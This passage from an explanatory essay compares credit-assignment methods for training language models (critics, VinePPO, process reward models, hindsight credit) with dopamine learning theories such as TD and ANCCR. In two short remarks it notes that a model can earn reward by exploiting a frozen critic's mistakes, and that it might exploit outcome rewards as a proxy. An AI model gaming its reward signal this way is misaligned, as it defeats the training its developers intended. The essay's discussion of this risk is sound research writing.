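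They then sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best one. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The critic did little better than that for most of the training and improved only slightly. This is a serious failure, because the critic's whole purpose in this scheme is to compare alternative steps. Yet it looked well trained by the usual measure, since its forecasts explained 70% to 90% of the variation in returns. A critic can probably achieve that by detecting which problems are easy and which attempts have already gone wrong, even if it can't distinguish between possible next steps.

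VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and three other methods on MATH and on grade-school problems, with models of 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters. PPO with the larger model reached 42.8% on MATH. The gap between the methods was wider on MATH than on the grade-school problems. VinePPO and PPO used the same settings apart from the value estimates, and Kazemnejad and colleagues had tuned those settings for PPO, so the result is good evidence that better credit assignment helped.

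The method costs more per update but needs fewer updates:

| | 1.1-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, seconds per update | 80 | 312 |
| VinePPO, seconds per update | 380 | 583 |
| Fewer updates to match PPO's best score | 9× | 2.8× |
| Less total time, as reported | 3.0× | 1.5× |

For the smaller model, the average times per update imply a saving closer to 1.9×. VinePPO also needs no critic, which takes 112 gigabytes of memory for the larger model.

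These solutions were at most 1,024 tokens long, and the computation needed rises steeply with length. If each continuation is about as long as the rest of the original solution, generating nine per boundary for a ten-step solution produces 45 times its length in extra text. For a 23,000-token solution with a boundary every 100 tokens, it produces over 1,000 times the solution's length. A trainer could use fewer boundaries, but then each step would be longer and its credit less precise. Restarting is also a problem for agents because, as Zhang points out, feeding the text back in doesn't restore the outside world. If an agent has deleted a file, restarting from the earlier text won't bring it back.

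### Which of these methods bootstrap

In the TD theory of dopamine, the same error signal corrects the forecast and guides choice, and it can do both before the outcome is known. The methods above match this theory to different degrees.

| Method | Source of the forecast | Credit for each token | Bootstraps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with λ = 0.95 throughout | Mostly the critic's own later forecasts | Mostly changes in the forecast | Yes |
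| PPO with λ = 1 throughout | Final outcomes | Outcome minus forecast | No |
| Yuan and colleagues' repair, and VAPO | Final outcomes | Mostly changes in the forecast | Only when assigning credit |
| VinePPO | Success rate of fresh continuations | Change in that rate | No |

Only the first fully matches the TD theory, and it is the one that collapsed on long solutions. The repair made critics useful by training their forecasts on outcomes, which is Monte Carlo learning. VAPO's results therefore support crediting steps by changes in a forecast, but not learning the forecast by TD. All of these methods also wait for complete answers before updating the model, whereas on the TD account an animal can learn in the middle of an attempt.

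Some work on agents stays closer to TD learning. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentPRM, a scorer that uses TD-based estimates to rate how promising an action is and how much progress it makes.

### Are the values of unfinished reasoning too hard to learn?

DeepSeek objected to critic models because a model often revises what it has written, so a partial solution is a poor guide to the final score. When Patel raised this, Sutskever replied that it showed a "lack of faith in deep learning". He was making a prediction about future critic models, which doesn't answer the objection.

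VinePPO provides a better answer. A value is the chance that this particular model will finish correctly, including by noticing its own mistakes, so a wrong line that the model usually corrects keeps a high value. Sampling continuations can measure that chance, so the quantity DeepSeek doubted is well defined and useful for training. Predicting it from the text alone is difficult because it requires knowing how the model that will continue tends to behave. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that even GPT-5 was inaccurate as a value model when it lacked enough information about the model it was judging. The model's behavior also changes during training, so the critic has to be updated too. In *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, Shao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ask whether the critic might forget the values of rare but important lines of reasoning as it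 does so. They offer no experiments, and the question remains open.

In 2026, researchers tried several ways to build better critics. *Bringing Value Models Back* argues that reading a single number straight off the network is too simple a computation for the task, so its critic reasons in words before rating the chance of success from 0 to 10. *TPPO* (2026), from October, gives examples of a PPO critic predicting a rise in value where continuations showed a fall, or the reverse. TPPO's own critic learns how much each piece of text changes the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), and adds up these changes. A rise in the chance of success from 40% to 70%, for example, adds about 1.25. The critic still trains on final outcomes, so this too is Monte Carlo learning.

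*S3AC* (2026), also from October, finds that the model produces few long, correct answers at the start of training, so the critic has few examples of them to learn from. The new value head also dominates the early updates. The paper therefore trains the critic before the main run, but acknowledges that methods without a critic remain widely used.

*Unlocking the Critic* (September 2026) makes the strongest claim that critics can work. It attributes the instability of earlier training to updates that were too large and noisy. Its method takes a critic from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics, freezes it, calibrates its forecasts and uses them as the only reward for further training. The paper reports that this matches training with a checker while using fewer resources, and that a well-trained critic is accurate enough over the later part of a solution, not just at the last token. Kazemnejad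 and colleagues, by contrast, had found that PPO's critic got worse as a solution went on. If the newer result holds up, critics can learn at least some of these values. But when a frozen critic is the only reward, the model can earn reward by exploiting the critic's mistakes, which is the risk that led DeepSeek to avoid learned judges.

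## Position three: judge whether each step is right

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which happens to be right. An outcome reward gives the student full marks. Credit based on a forecast of success would also favor crossing out the sixes, because it leads to the right answer. Under the third position, *process supervision*, a person or a model judges the step itself, and this step earns nothing because it is wrong.

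*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) gives two main reasons to prefer judging each step. Step judgments show exactly where a solution went wrong, so the learner doesn't have to work that out from many failures. They also directly reward reasoning that people endorse, whereas a correct final answer is only a proxy for good reasoning that a model might learn to exploit. Ilya Sutskever, who later argued for value functions, was a co-author.

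Right answers often rest on faulty reasoning. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level mathematics check solutions by 12 open models. Among solutions with right answers, the experts found an error in 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for the competition set MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. These 2024 models were much weaker than today's. The experts also counted a missing justification as an error and didn't record error types, so some of these solutions may have had gaps but no false statements.

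### How people labeled 800,000 steps

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, fine-tuned GPT-4 to write solutions to MATH problems with one step per line. Human labelers then marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. The paper describes these categories in two ways:

| Label | Main text | Instructions to labelers |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Correct and reasonable | Meets the standard for neutral and also moves toward the solution |
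| Neutral | Ambiguous, such as a valid but poor suggestion | Correct, reasonable and easy to check |
| Negative | Incorrect or unreasonable | Anything else |

Labelers judged progress as well as correctness, as instructed. But Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive when they scored solutions, which removed most of the judgment about progress from the scores.

For about 95% of the data, labelers stopped at the first step they marked negative. This kept the work manageable and made the comparison with outcome labels cleaner. If a solution is wrong, both kinds of label show that it contains a mistake, and the step labels add only the location of the first one. Steps after the first mistake are also hard to judge. As Zheng, Zhang and colleagues point out, if a solution calculates x = 2 when x is really 3, the algebra that follows may be valid and still not lead to the correct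 answer.

The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions with wrong answers that their current process reward model (PRM) rated highly, since these exposed its mistakes. Only 14% of the labeled solutions reached the correct answer, although 73% of the steps were correct. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions in roughly this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

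The PRM learned to predict the label after each step. Its score for a whole solution was the probability that every step was right, which it calculated by multiplying the step probabilities:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Multiplying the step scores gives a solution with ten steps at 0.95 each a score of 0.60. If one of those steps drops to 0.1, the solution's score falls to 0.06. Taking the lowest step score instead would give 0.95 and 0.1. The product slightly penalizes long solutions, but the choice of method made little difference. Accuracy stayed between 77.4% and 78.2% across both methods, whether neutral steps were counted as positive or negative.

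Those figures come from a test in which GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems and the PRM picked one per problem. Its picks had the right answer 78.2% of the time. An outcome reward model, which learns to predict whether a whole solution is right, did only slightly better than a majority vote. The PRM clearly beat both, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 newer exam questions, with 100 solutions each, the PRM scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

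The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on a small scale. They used the large PRM to label the same solutions for smaller reward models. Models trained on step labels performed better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data, even when the large PRM also supplied the outcome labels and rejected right answers with bad reasoning. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found little difference between the two kinds of supervision, but it used grade-school problems and far fewer labels.

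This is strong evidence that step labels help a model choose among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately didn't train the solution-writing model with the PRM, so they didn't test step labels as a training signal. They also graded each chosen solution by its final answer, so their results don't show how often the chosen reasoning was sound.

The PRM missed some errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The PRM accepted the model's count of five outcomes out of 30 in which the bags end up the same. The correct count is ten, because Bob has two balls of the color that Alice gave him.

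### One name for two kinds of score

Labels like these are expensive, so researchers looked for a way to produce them automatically. A team from DeepSeek, Peking University and other institutions proposed the best-known method in *Math-Shepherd* (2023). *Math-Shepherd* defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To estimate this, a language model called the "completer" continues the solution from that step eight times, much as in VinePPO. The step's *soft label* is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer, and its *hard label* is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

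The soft label is therefore a value estimate. Yet a model that learns from such labels also goes by the name "process reward model", even though it forecasts success, and Lightman and colleagues' PRM judges correctness. The two can disagree, as these invented cases show:

| Step | Correct? | Average soft label | Hard label from 8 tries | Change in chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates a question that the model solves 60% of the time | Yes | 0.60 | 1, almost always | 0 |
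| Makes a slip that the model usually catches, lowering its chance from 60% to 54% | No | 0.54 | 1, almost always | −0.06 |
| Opens a problem correctly that the model solves once in 1,000 tries | Yes | 0.001 | 0, about 99% of the time | About 0 |

The restatement is correct but useless, so a judge of correctness approves it, while a learner that credits changes in value gives it no credit. The slip is wrong, but a hard label almost always marks it as right because the model recovers. The opening is correct, but a hard label usually marks it as wrong because the model rarely reaches the answer from there. Lightman and colleagues report a problem of this kind, simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which GPT-4 solved in 0.1% of attempts. Their PRM still recognized a correct solution when one appeared.

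More continuations make hard labels more lenient. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, the step passes 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% with eight. *Math-Shepherd* found a similar effect in 160 hand-labeled steps. Hard labels agreed with the human labels 86% of the time with four continuations, and less often with more. Those steps came from grade-school problems, where a capable completer seldom fails after a correct step, so agreement is probably lower on hard problems.

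Another approach, used in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), is to judge a step by how much it changes a reward model's score. With accurate values, this would handle the restatement and the hard problem correctly, because neither step lowers the chance of success. It could still miss the slip, which lowers the chance by only six points.

### Which labels teach a model to find mistakes

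ProcessBench tests the ability to find mistakes directly. It contains 3,400 solutions, and a judge must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its score, F1, combines the judge's accuracy on faulty solutions, a, with its accuracy on sound ones, b:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A judge that approves everything gets a = 0 and therefore scores 0.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared labels from continuations, from a language model acting as judge and from people. They trained PRMs on each kind of label, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model. They then tested each PRM on ProcessBench and on picking the best of eight solutions. For the second test, they graded the picks by final answer and averaged the scores over seven sets of problems.

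| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations (new data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels were clearly best for finding errors, even though they were the smallest set and covered only MATH problems. The new continuation labels were best for picking answers in best-of-8. That would be expected if continuation labels teach a model to forecast success, which is what best-of-8 rewards. A PRM can lose points on best-of-8 by rejecting a right answer because of faulty reasoning. However, the best-of-8 differences were small, and a majority vote beat all four PRMs with 66.2%.

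The gap is widest when the answer is right but the reasoning is wrong. On those ProcessBench cases, the PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* data located the error 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on human labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also examined PRMs released by other teams. Four of these gave the final step, which contains the answer, their lowest score in more than 40% of solutions, so they were partly judging outcomes.

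Mixing up the two kinds of score also leads to wrong estimates. If three steps in a row each leave a 50% chance of success, multiplying them gives 12.5%, but the chance at the end is still 50% because the last value already takes the earlier steps into account. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on continuations, while the product or minimum worked better for those trained on judgments of correctness.

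To fix this, they kept a solution only when the continuations and the language-model judge gave the same location for the first error. This discarded about 60% of the 860,000 samples, but the resulting PRM did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. With a larger filtered set, their 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 and their 72-billion-parameter PRM 78.3. They counted a step as right if any of eight continuations succeeded. Stricter thresholds made results worse, perhaps because they mislabel correct steps in hard problems.

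### Judges that reason before they decide

The PRMs described so far read a solution and output a score for each step. A *generative PRM* first writes out a check of the step and then gives its verdict. General-purpose reasoning models could already do this in 2024 without being trained as PRMs. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues asked them to find the first error in a solution, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench, well above GPT-4o's 61.9. An open reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, scored 71.5. In one case, it checked a claim that cos θ = cos(180° − θ) by trying θ = 30° and found that the two sides had opposite signs.

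Researchers then trained smaller models to do the same. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) used 8,000 step labels, about 1% of PRM800K, and its 14-billion-parameter judge beat score-only PRMs trained on roughly 100 times as much data. *GenPRM* (2025) describes a judge that also writes and runs code to check each step. After training on 23,000 examples, its 7-billion-parameter version beat the 72-billion-parameter PRM from Zhang and colleagues on ProcessBench. It used extra computation for each judgment, so running the smaller model doesn't necessarily take less computation overall.

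Findings from 2026 conflict on whether step labels are still necessary. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) reports that its method improved on an ordinary supervised PRM by 9.2%. But Zhang and colleagues' PRM from January 2025 still did best overall in the paper's ProcessBench comparison, a result the paper attributes to large-scale step labels. A PRM trained on automatically guessed labels did very badly.

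*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from the same month, trains a judge without step labels. The judge reasons about a solution, predicts whether its answer is right and earns reward only for that prediction. Checking each step properly should make the prediction more accurate, so training should strengthen the checking too. According to the paper, this works when the validity of the steps determines the outcome. That condition often fails on hard problems, as the 51.8% figure for Omni-MATH shows. On such problems, a judge can correctly predict that the answer is right while overlooking a faulty step.

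### Objections to judging steps

DeepSeek's first objection was that steps are hard to define. Lightman and colleagues avoided the problem by training GPT-4 to put each step on its own line. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues found that line breaks split some solutions into fragments and left others in long blocks, so they had a language model divide them again. When step scores are multiplied, splitting one step rated 0.9 into three lines rated 0.9 each would lower the score from 0.9 to 0.73. Re-dividing the text is a reasonable fix for ProcessBench, whose solutions average five to nine steps, but nobody has shown that it works as well for 23,000 tokens of exploratory reasoning.

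A PRM need not penalize exploration. In one of Lightman and colleagues' examples, the model tries a number, finds that it fails and tries another. The PRM rates every line as correct, because each line accurately reports what happened, including the failed guess. A false claim that the model later withdraws is harder to handle. Under the first-error rule, the solution fails at the false claim, even if every later step is correct.

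It is also unclear who should decide what is correct. For ProcessBench, three to five experts looked for the first error in each solution, and Zheng, Zhang and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed. Even among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts all agreed only 47.8% of the time, despite having reference solutions. Agreement was much higher on easy problems, so human judgment is least reliable on hard problems, where good supervision would be most useful.

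*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing learned judges with automatic checks based on the input and output types that each operation declares. These checks need no step labels, and a model can't pass them by sounding convincing. But an operation can have the right type and still be the wrong thing to do, so the checks cover only part of what a mathematician means by "correct".

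The cost of step labels has become a weaker objection. Besides the generative PRMs, *FreePRM* (2025) describes a judge trained without step labels that came fairly close on ProcessBench to one trained on PRM800K. But cheap labels have limits. When Zhang and colleagues replaced human labelers with a language model, they got over three times as many samples, but the ProcessBench score was ten points lower.

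DeepSeek's worry that human standards may exclude good but unfamiliar methods is harder to answer. In principle, judging whether a step is valid doesn't penalize unfamiliar methods, and Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions from their labelers to avoid favoring one path. But the labelers could also reject a step as unreasonable, and a judge who can't follow an argument may reject it too. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) analyzes how much harm wrongly rejecting a step can do when a checker approves each step before the next is written. In one constructed case, a single rejection of a correct step leaves the solver producing wrong steps from then on. Supporters of process supervision may accept losing some good methods in exchange for reasoning that people can follow, though the loss will grow as models' knowledge exceeds that of their judges.

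Outside mathematics and code, there may be no agreed standard for judging a step. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) notes that step-based methods struggle in open-ended domains. Agents' actions are also hard to judge this way. Opening one file before another is neither correct nor incorrect in itself, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* points out that developers have to estimate the value of such an action from the eventual outcome. An agent PRM trained on these estimates is a value model, so it assigns credit in the way position two describes.

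## Position four: look back from the reward for its causes

Supporters of the fourth position think that animals learn about cues by searching their memory when a reward arrives, rather than by passing forecasts backward from moment to moment. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a TD learner, which estimates how much reward follows a cue, with a retrospective learner, which estimates how often the cue precedes a reward.

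Jeong and colleagues think that looking back is easier because rewards are much rarer than cues. A mouse that predicts forward has to keep track of what follows every sound and smell, while one that looks back only has to remember recent events and search that memory when something important happens.

### How ANCCR works

Their model is ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), short for adjusted net contingency for causal relations. It works as follows:

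1. Each event leaves an eligibility trace, which starts at 1 and fades as e^(−t/T). Here t is the time since the event and T sets how long the memory lasts. Traces of repeated events add up.
2. The model tracks the average strength of a cue's trace at the moments when rewards arrive, and its average strength at all times. The first minus the second is the backward contingency.
3. Bayes' rule turns the backward association into a forward prediction: p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue). If a tone precedes every reward but sounds twice as often as rewards come, a reward follows half of the tones.
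4. The model combines the backward and forward measures into a net contingency. Once this passes a threshold, the model records that the cue causes the reward.
5. The model then signals how much each event deserves an explanation of its own. On this theory, dopamine carries that signal.

The following example is invented. Rewards come at random, once a minute on average, and T is 12 seconds.

| Sound | Average trace at rewards | Average trace at all times | Backward contingency |
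|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, 3 seconds before every reward | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Random clicks, one a minute | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Random clicks, ten a minute | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

The frequent clicks have the strongest trace when the reward arrives, but they get no credit because their trace is just as strong at other times.

In simple form, the signal in the last step is:

signal at a cue = net contingency with the reward × worth of the reward − the part that known causes already explain

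A tone that leads to water therefore gets a strong signal, and the learner starts looking for whatever precedes the tone. The signal for the water shrinks once the learner attributes the water to the tone. In simulations, the signal also dips when an expected reward fails to arrive. ANCCR reproduces the three results from Schultz's monkeys that made the TD theory famous, so Jeong and colleagues had to design new experiments to tell the theories apart.

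The backward association changes only when a reward arrives. If rewards stop altogether, the animal can learn that none are coming and still remember that the tone used to precede them.

### The problem of representing time

Jeong and colleagues' main objection to TD learning concerns time. In the background section's example, the wait for water was divided into three one-second states, and the error reached the start of the odor on trial 4. With a 30-second wait divided into 30 such states, the error in one-step TD learning would not reach the odor's start until trial 31. Longer states would speed this up but would represent short waits less precisely. Jeong and colleagues report that ANCCR learned the structure of simulated environments whose timescales differed by a factor of a hundred, while standard TD models did not.

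A chain of states also needs a starting point, and a mouse new to the task has no reason to start timing at the odor rather than at some other smell or sound. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues point out in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* that ready-made states would have to contain information the animal can acquire only by learning.

The usual states can fail even when the rule is simple. Suppose sugar water arrives three seconds after each tone, but the tones come at random, so a second tone sometimes sounds while the mouse is still waiting. If the chain of states restarts at every tone, the learner treats the first reward as lost, even though both rewards are still coming.

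Jeong and colleagues concede that TD learning might fit their data with some other set of states. Researchers can choose the states freely, which makes the general theory very hard to refute. The objection therefore counts more against the conventional choice of states than against bootstrapping.

### Contingency and relative timing

ANCCR builds on an older argument by the psychologist Charles Gallistel and his colleagues that learning depends on contingency, or how much a cue changes the chance of an outcome, and that pairing a cue with a reward is not enough. The classic evidence comes from the 1960s, when Robert Rescorla gave rats shocks during a tone and varied how often shocks also came without it. When shocks were equally likely with and without the tone, the rats did not learn to fear it, although tone and shock had often coincided.

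Relative timing matters too. Gallistel and his colleagues compare the average wait for a reward with the wait after the cue appears. If rewards come every 60 seconds on average and a tone means one is 3 seconds away, the ratio is 20. Waits of 600 and 30 seconds give the same ratio, so the animal should need about the same number of trials to learn.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that the amount animals learned from each reward grew in proportion to the time between rewards. When rewards are ten times as far apart, animals learn about ten times as much from each one, so an hour of training has roughly the same effect either way. ANCCR predicts this because both terms in Bayes' rule have to cover the same stretch of the past. If that stretch contains fewer rewards, each one must change the estimate more.

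A learner can also measure contingency by looking forward, comparing how often rewards follow the cue with how often they come at other times. Suppose an experimenter keeps rewarding every tone but adds an equal number of rewards without a tone. Reward still follows 100% of tones, but tones now precede only 50% of rewards. Contingency falls whether it is measured forward or backward, so a more careful experiment is needed to tell which measure a learner uses. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends the backward version against Qian and colleagues, who argue for the forward one.

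### Prediction errors without TD learning

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a different way to do without TD learning. In *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, he suggested that the brain predicts only the reward due in the next moment, perhaps the next second, and corrects that prediction by what arrives:

error = reward received − reward predicted for that moment

This formula has no term for the value of the next state, so later forecasts don't correct earlier ones. Byrnes was following PVLV, a model by Randall O'Reilly and colleagues.

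He had two main reasons. In experiments, dopamine at the cue rises faster than dopamine at the reward falls, whereas he expected the two to change at the same rate under TD learning. Simple TD learning also wrongly predicts that when a reward comes early, dopamine will still dip at the time the reward was originally due.

Without long-range values, the proposal needs another way to weigh distant outcomes. Byrnes gave the example of a restaurant trip with a scary drive and a good meal. Thinking about the trip would trigger learned reactions to both, and the brainstem and hypothalamus would then evaluate the combination. He thought people do this poorly anyway.

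Byrnes has since abandoned the idea. In January 2023 he added a note that the article had important errors, and he later called this part "a very strange proposal". The idea still shows that evidence against TD learning need not support ANCCR, since a brain could use neither TD learning nor a backward search for causes.

### Rereading a finished attempt

A language model that has finished a task has a written record of its attempt and can reread it knowing how it ended. Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues supplied the theory in 2019 under the name *hindsight credit assignment*. It compares how likely the learner was to take an action with how likely that action is among attempts that succeeded. By Bayes' rule, from any given point in an attempt:

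p(action | success) / p(action) = p(success | action) / p(success)

In the example from the background section, a good line raises the chance of a right answer from 40% to 70%. The line is therefore 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 times as common in successful attempts as in attempts generally. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by the original 0.4 gives the line's advantage, +0.3. The poor line that follows lowers the chance from 70% to 50%, so its advantage is (0.5/0.7 − 1) × 0.7 = −0.2. With exact probabilities, looking back gives the same credit as a perfect forecast. In practice, the two methods differ in what the learner has to estimate.

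According to *GraphHCA* (2026), the hard part is estimating how likely an action is once the outcome is known. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a separate model to do it. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used the agent's own language model instead. Their method, HCAPO, has four steps:

1. The agent attempts a task several times, and each attempt gets an outcome reward.
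2. The trainer shows the model each situation again, this time with the successful final state added to the prompt, and records how probable the model now finds the action it took. The model writes nothing new, so this takes only about 8% of training time.
3. The trainer divides each action's score by the average score for that attempt and limits extreme ratios.
4. The trainer multiplies the ratio by the outcome reward, standardizes the results across the group, and adds them to GRPO's equal credit. In successful attempts, it sets negative corrections to zero.

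Tan and colleagues tested HCAPO on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online store. These are the success rates for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| PPO with a critic | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% |

GiGPO works forward, finding attempts that reached the same situation and comparing the actions taken there by how the attempts ended. HCAPO's lead over GiGPO is smaller than the variation between runs, so these results support step-level credit but don't show that looking back is better than working forward.

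The gain over GRPO may also be smaller than it appears, because Tan and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers. Wang and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO and got 83.6% on ALFWorld, which would reduce HCAPO's lead from about 14 points to 8. Their GRPO score on WebShop was about the same as the one in the table.

HCAPO made the agent more concise, with about 5.8 steps per WebShop attempt compared with 7.8 under GRPO. Tan and colleagues also report that the agent took fewer redundant actions, but they defined an action as redundant if its hindsight score was low. Since training favors actions with high scores, the lower step count is better evidence that the agent became more concise.

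HCAPO is weakest on failed attempts. If failure earns 0, multiplying by the outcome reward gives every action 0, however good or bad it was, so the agent gets no help in finding the action that made it fail.

Step 3 also departs from the theory. Tan and colleagues consider an action's ordinary probability intractable, because an agent could write so many different texts, and they use the attempt's average score in its place. Here is how that could go wrong, with invented numbers and no limit on the ratios:

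| Action | Ordinary probability | Probability given success | Ratio in the theory | Ratio in HCAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks through the only door | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| Opens the right cabinet | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| Picks up the mug | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.06 |

HCAPO gives its lowest ratio to opening the right cabinet, even though that was the decisive step. The method may therefore work partly by reinforcing actions that look obvious in hindsight. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that small models may judge their past actions poorly, and that a prompt that includes the outcome differs from anything the agent sees while acting.

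### How the animal theory and the language-model methods compare

ANCCR and HCAPO both start from the outcome, and neither passes errors back from one step to the previous one. Otherwise they are less alike than the word "hindsight" suggests. ANCCR gathers statistics over many rewards, while HCAPO uses a language model's existing knowledge of the world to judge a single attempt. ANCCR also subtracts a cue's baseline presence, and HCAPO has no such baseline for each action. In ANCCR, dopamine marks which events deserve an explanation, a role with no counterpart in HCAPO because the programmer decides what counts as success.

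ANCCR also produces a forecast that the mouse can use the next time it hears the tone. Hindsight credit changes a language model's training but gives the agent little guidance during a task, as Wang and colleagues object.

### Memory and the list of candidates

The main objection to looking back is that it requires a memory of what happened and a list of possible causes. The learner can't find early causes if the memory fades too soon, and it wastes effort and connects unrelated events if the memory lasts too long.

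Floeder and colleagues reply that memory should last longer when events are rarer. In their simulations, T is a fifth of the average time between rewards, or 3.4 seconds when rewards come every 17 seconds and 12.8 seconds when they come every 64. But the animal then has to know the reward rate before it can set its memory, and Jeong and colleagues assume that it does. Rats can also link a taste to an illness that begins hours later, which a trace of a few seconds could not explain. *Learning temporal relationships between symbols with Laplace Neural Manifolds* describes how the brain could calculate both backward and forward associations without settling on one timescale, by keeping traces that fade at many different speeds.

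The list of candidate causes is harder to defend, because researchers have to decide what counts as an event. ANCCR needs only one trace for each kind of event, much less than a full record. But to simulate a tone that changed pitch over eight seconds, Floeder and colleagues treated it as eight separate cues. They added the end of the tone as a ninth because real mice had started licking faster at that point. TD learning has a similar weakness, since researchers have to choose its states.

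A language model's transcript provides both the memory and the list, but the list may be incomplete. Zhang proves that a text record may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent restarts a server in half of its attempts, waits in the other half, and always succeeds. It restarts exactly when the server has a fault that the log doesn't record. If waiting would fail whenever there is a fault, and restarting a healthy server is harmless, then restarting helps on average. If waiting is always safe, and restarting a healthy server would ruin the task, then restarting hurts on average. The logs are identical in both cases. To find out which is true, someone would have to restore the server to its earlier state and try the other action.

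## One solution scored four ways

The four positions are easiest to compare on a single solution. In this invented example, a model attempts the same problem 1,000 times and gets the right answer 500 times. It always starts by restating the problem. It then gets the algebra right in 600 attempts and makes a slip in 400. After a slip it sometimes checks its work, and whenever it does, it finds and fixes the slip.

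| What the model does | Attempts | Right answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| Gets the algebra right | 600 | 420 | 70% |
| Makes a slip | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Makes a slip, then checks | 80 | 56 | 70% |
| Makes a slip, doesn't check | 320 | 24 | 7.5% |

Each success rate is the value at that point. A repaired attempt is as likely to succeed as one that never went wrong, so both have a value of 0.7.

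The example is one of the 56 attempts in which the model makes a mistake, corrects it and gets the right answer. The last column shows how often each step occurs in successful attempts and in all attempts. ANCCR makes the same sort of comparison with a base rate.

| Step | Value | Uniform outcome credit | TD error | Correctness label | In successes / in all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0.5 → 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | +1 | 100% / 100% |
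| Makes a slip | 0.5 → 0.2 | +0.5 | −0.3 | −1 | 16% / 40% |
| Checks and repairs | 0.2 → 0.7 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 | 11.2% / 8% |
| Finishes correctly | 0.7 → reward of 1 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +1 | 100% / 50% |

With a baseline of 0.5, uniform credit gives every step +0.5, so training on this attempt makes both the slip and the repair more likely. The other three schemes penalize the slip. But the labels don't show how much a step mattered. The repair gets the same +1 as the restatement, even though the repair raised the chance of success by 50 percentage points and the restatement didn't change it.

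*TRIAGE* (2026) describes a real attempt like this one. An agent completed a household task in 34 steps but spent 15 in a row examining the same fridge. GRPO gave all 34 steps the same positive credit. A manual review classified five steps as decisive and eight as useful exploration.

### Looking back needs the right comparison

The hindsight formula from the previous section turns the percentages in the last column into credit. For the slip, it gives (0.16/0.40 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.3, the same as the TD error. For the check, it gives (0.112/0.08 − 1) × 0.5 = +0.2, well below the TD error of +0.5.

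The check's score is too low because the model only checks after a slip, when its chances of success have already fallen. A fair comparison uses only attempts that contain a slip. Among these, checks occur in 70% of successful attempts and 20% of all attempts, so the check's score becomes (0.7/0.2 − 1) × 0.2 = +0.5.

The wrong comparison can even make a helpful step look harmful. Suppose only 32 of the 80 checked attempts succeeded. Checking after a slip would still raise the success rate from 7.5% to 40%. But checks would now appear in only 6.7% of successful attempts and 8% of all attempts, so a learner that counted over all attempts would rate checking as harmful. Similarly, people who take a heart drug may die sooner than people who don't, because mostly people with heart disease take it.

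### One surplus, copied or divided

The four TD errors add up to +0.5, which is the credit that uniform scoring gives each step. Writing V₁ to V₄ for the values before each step shows why:

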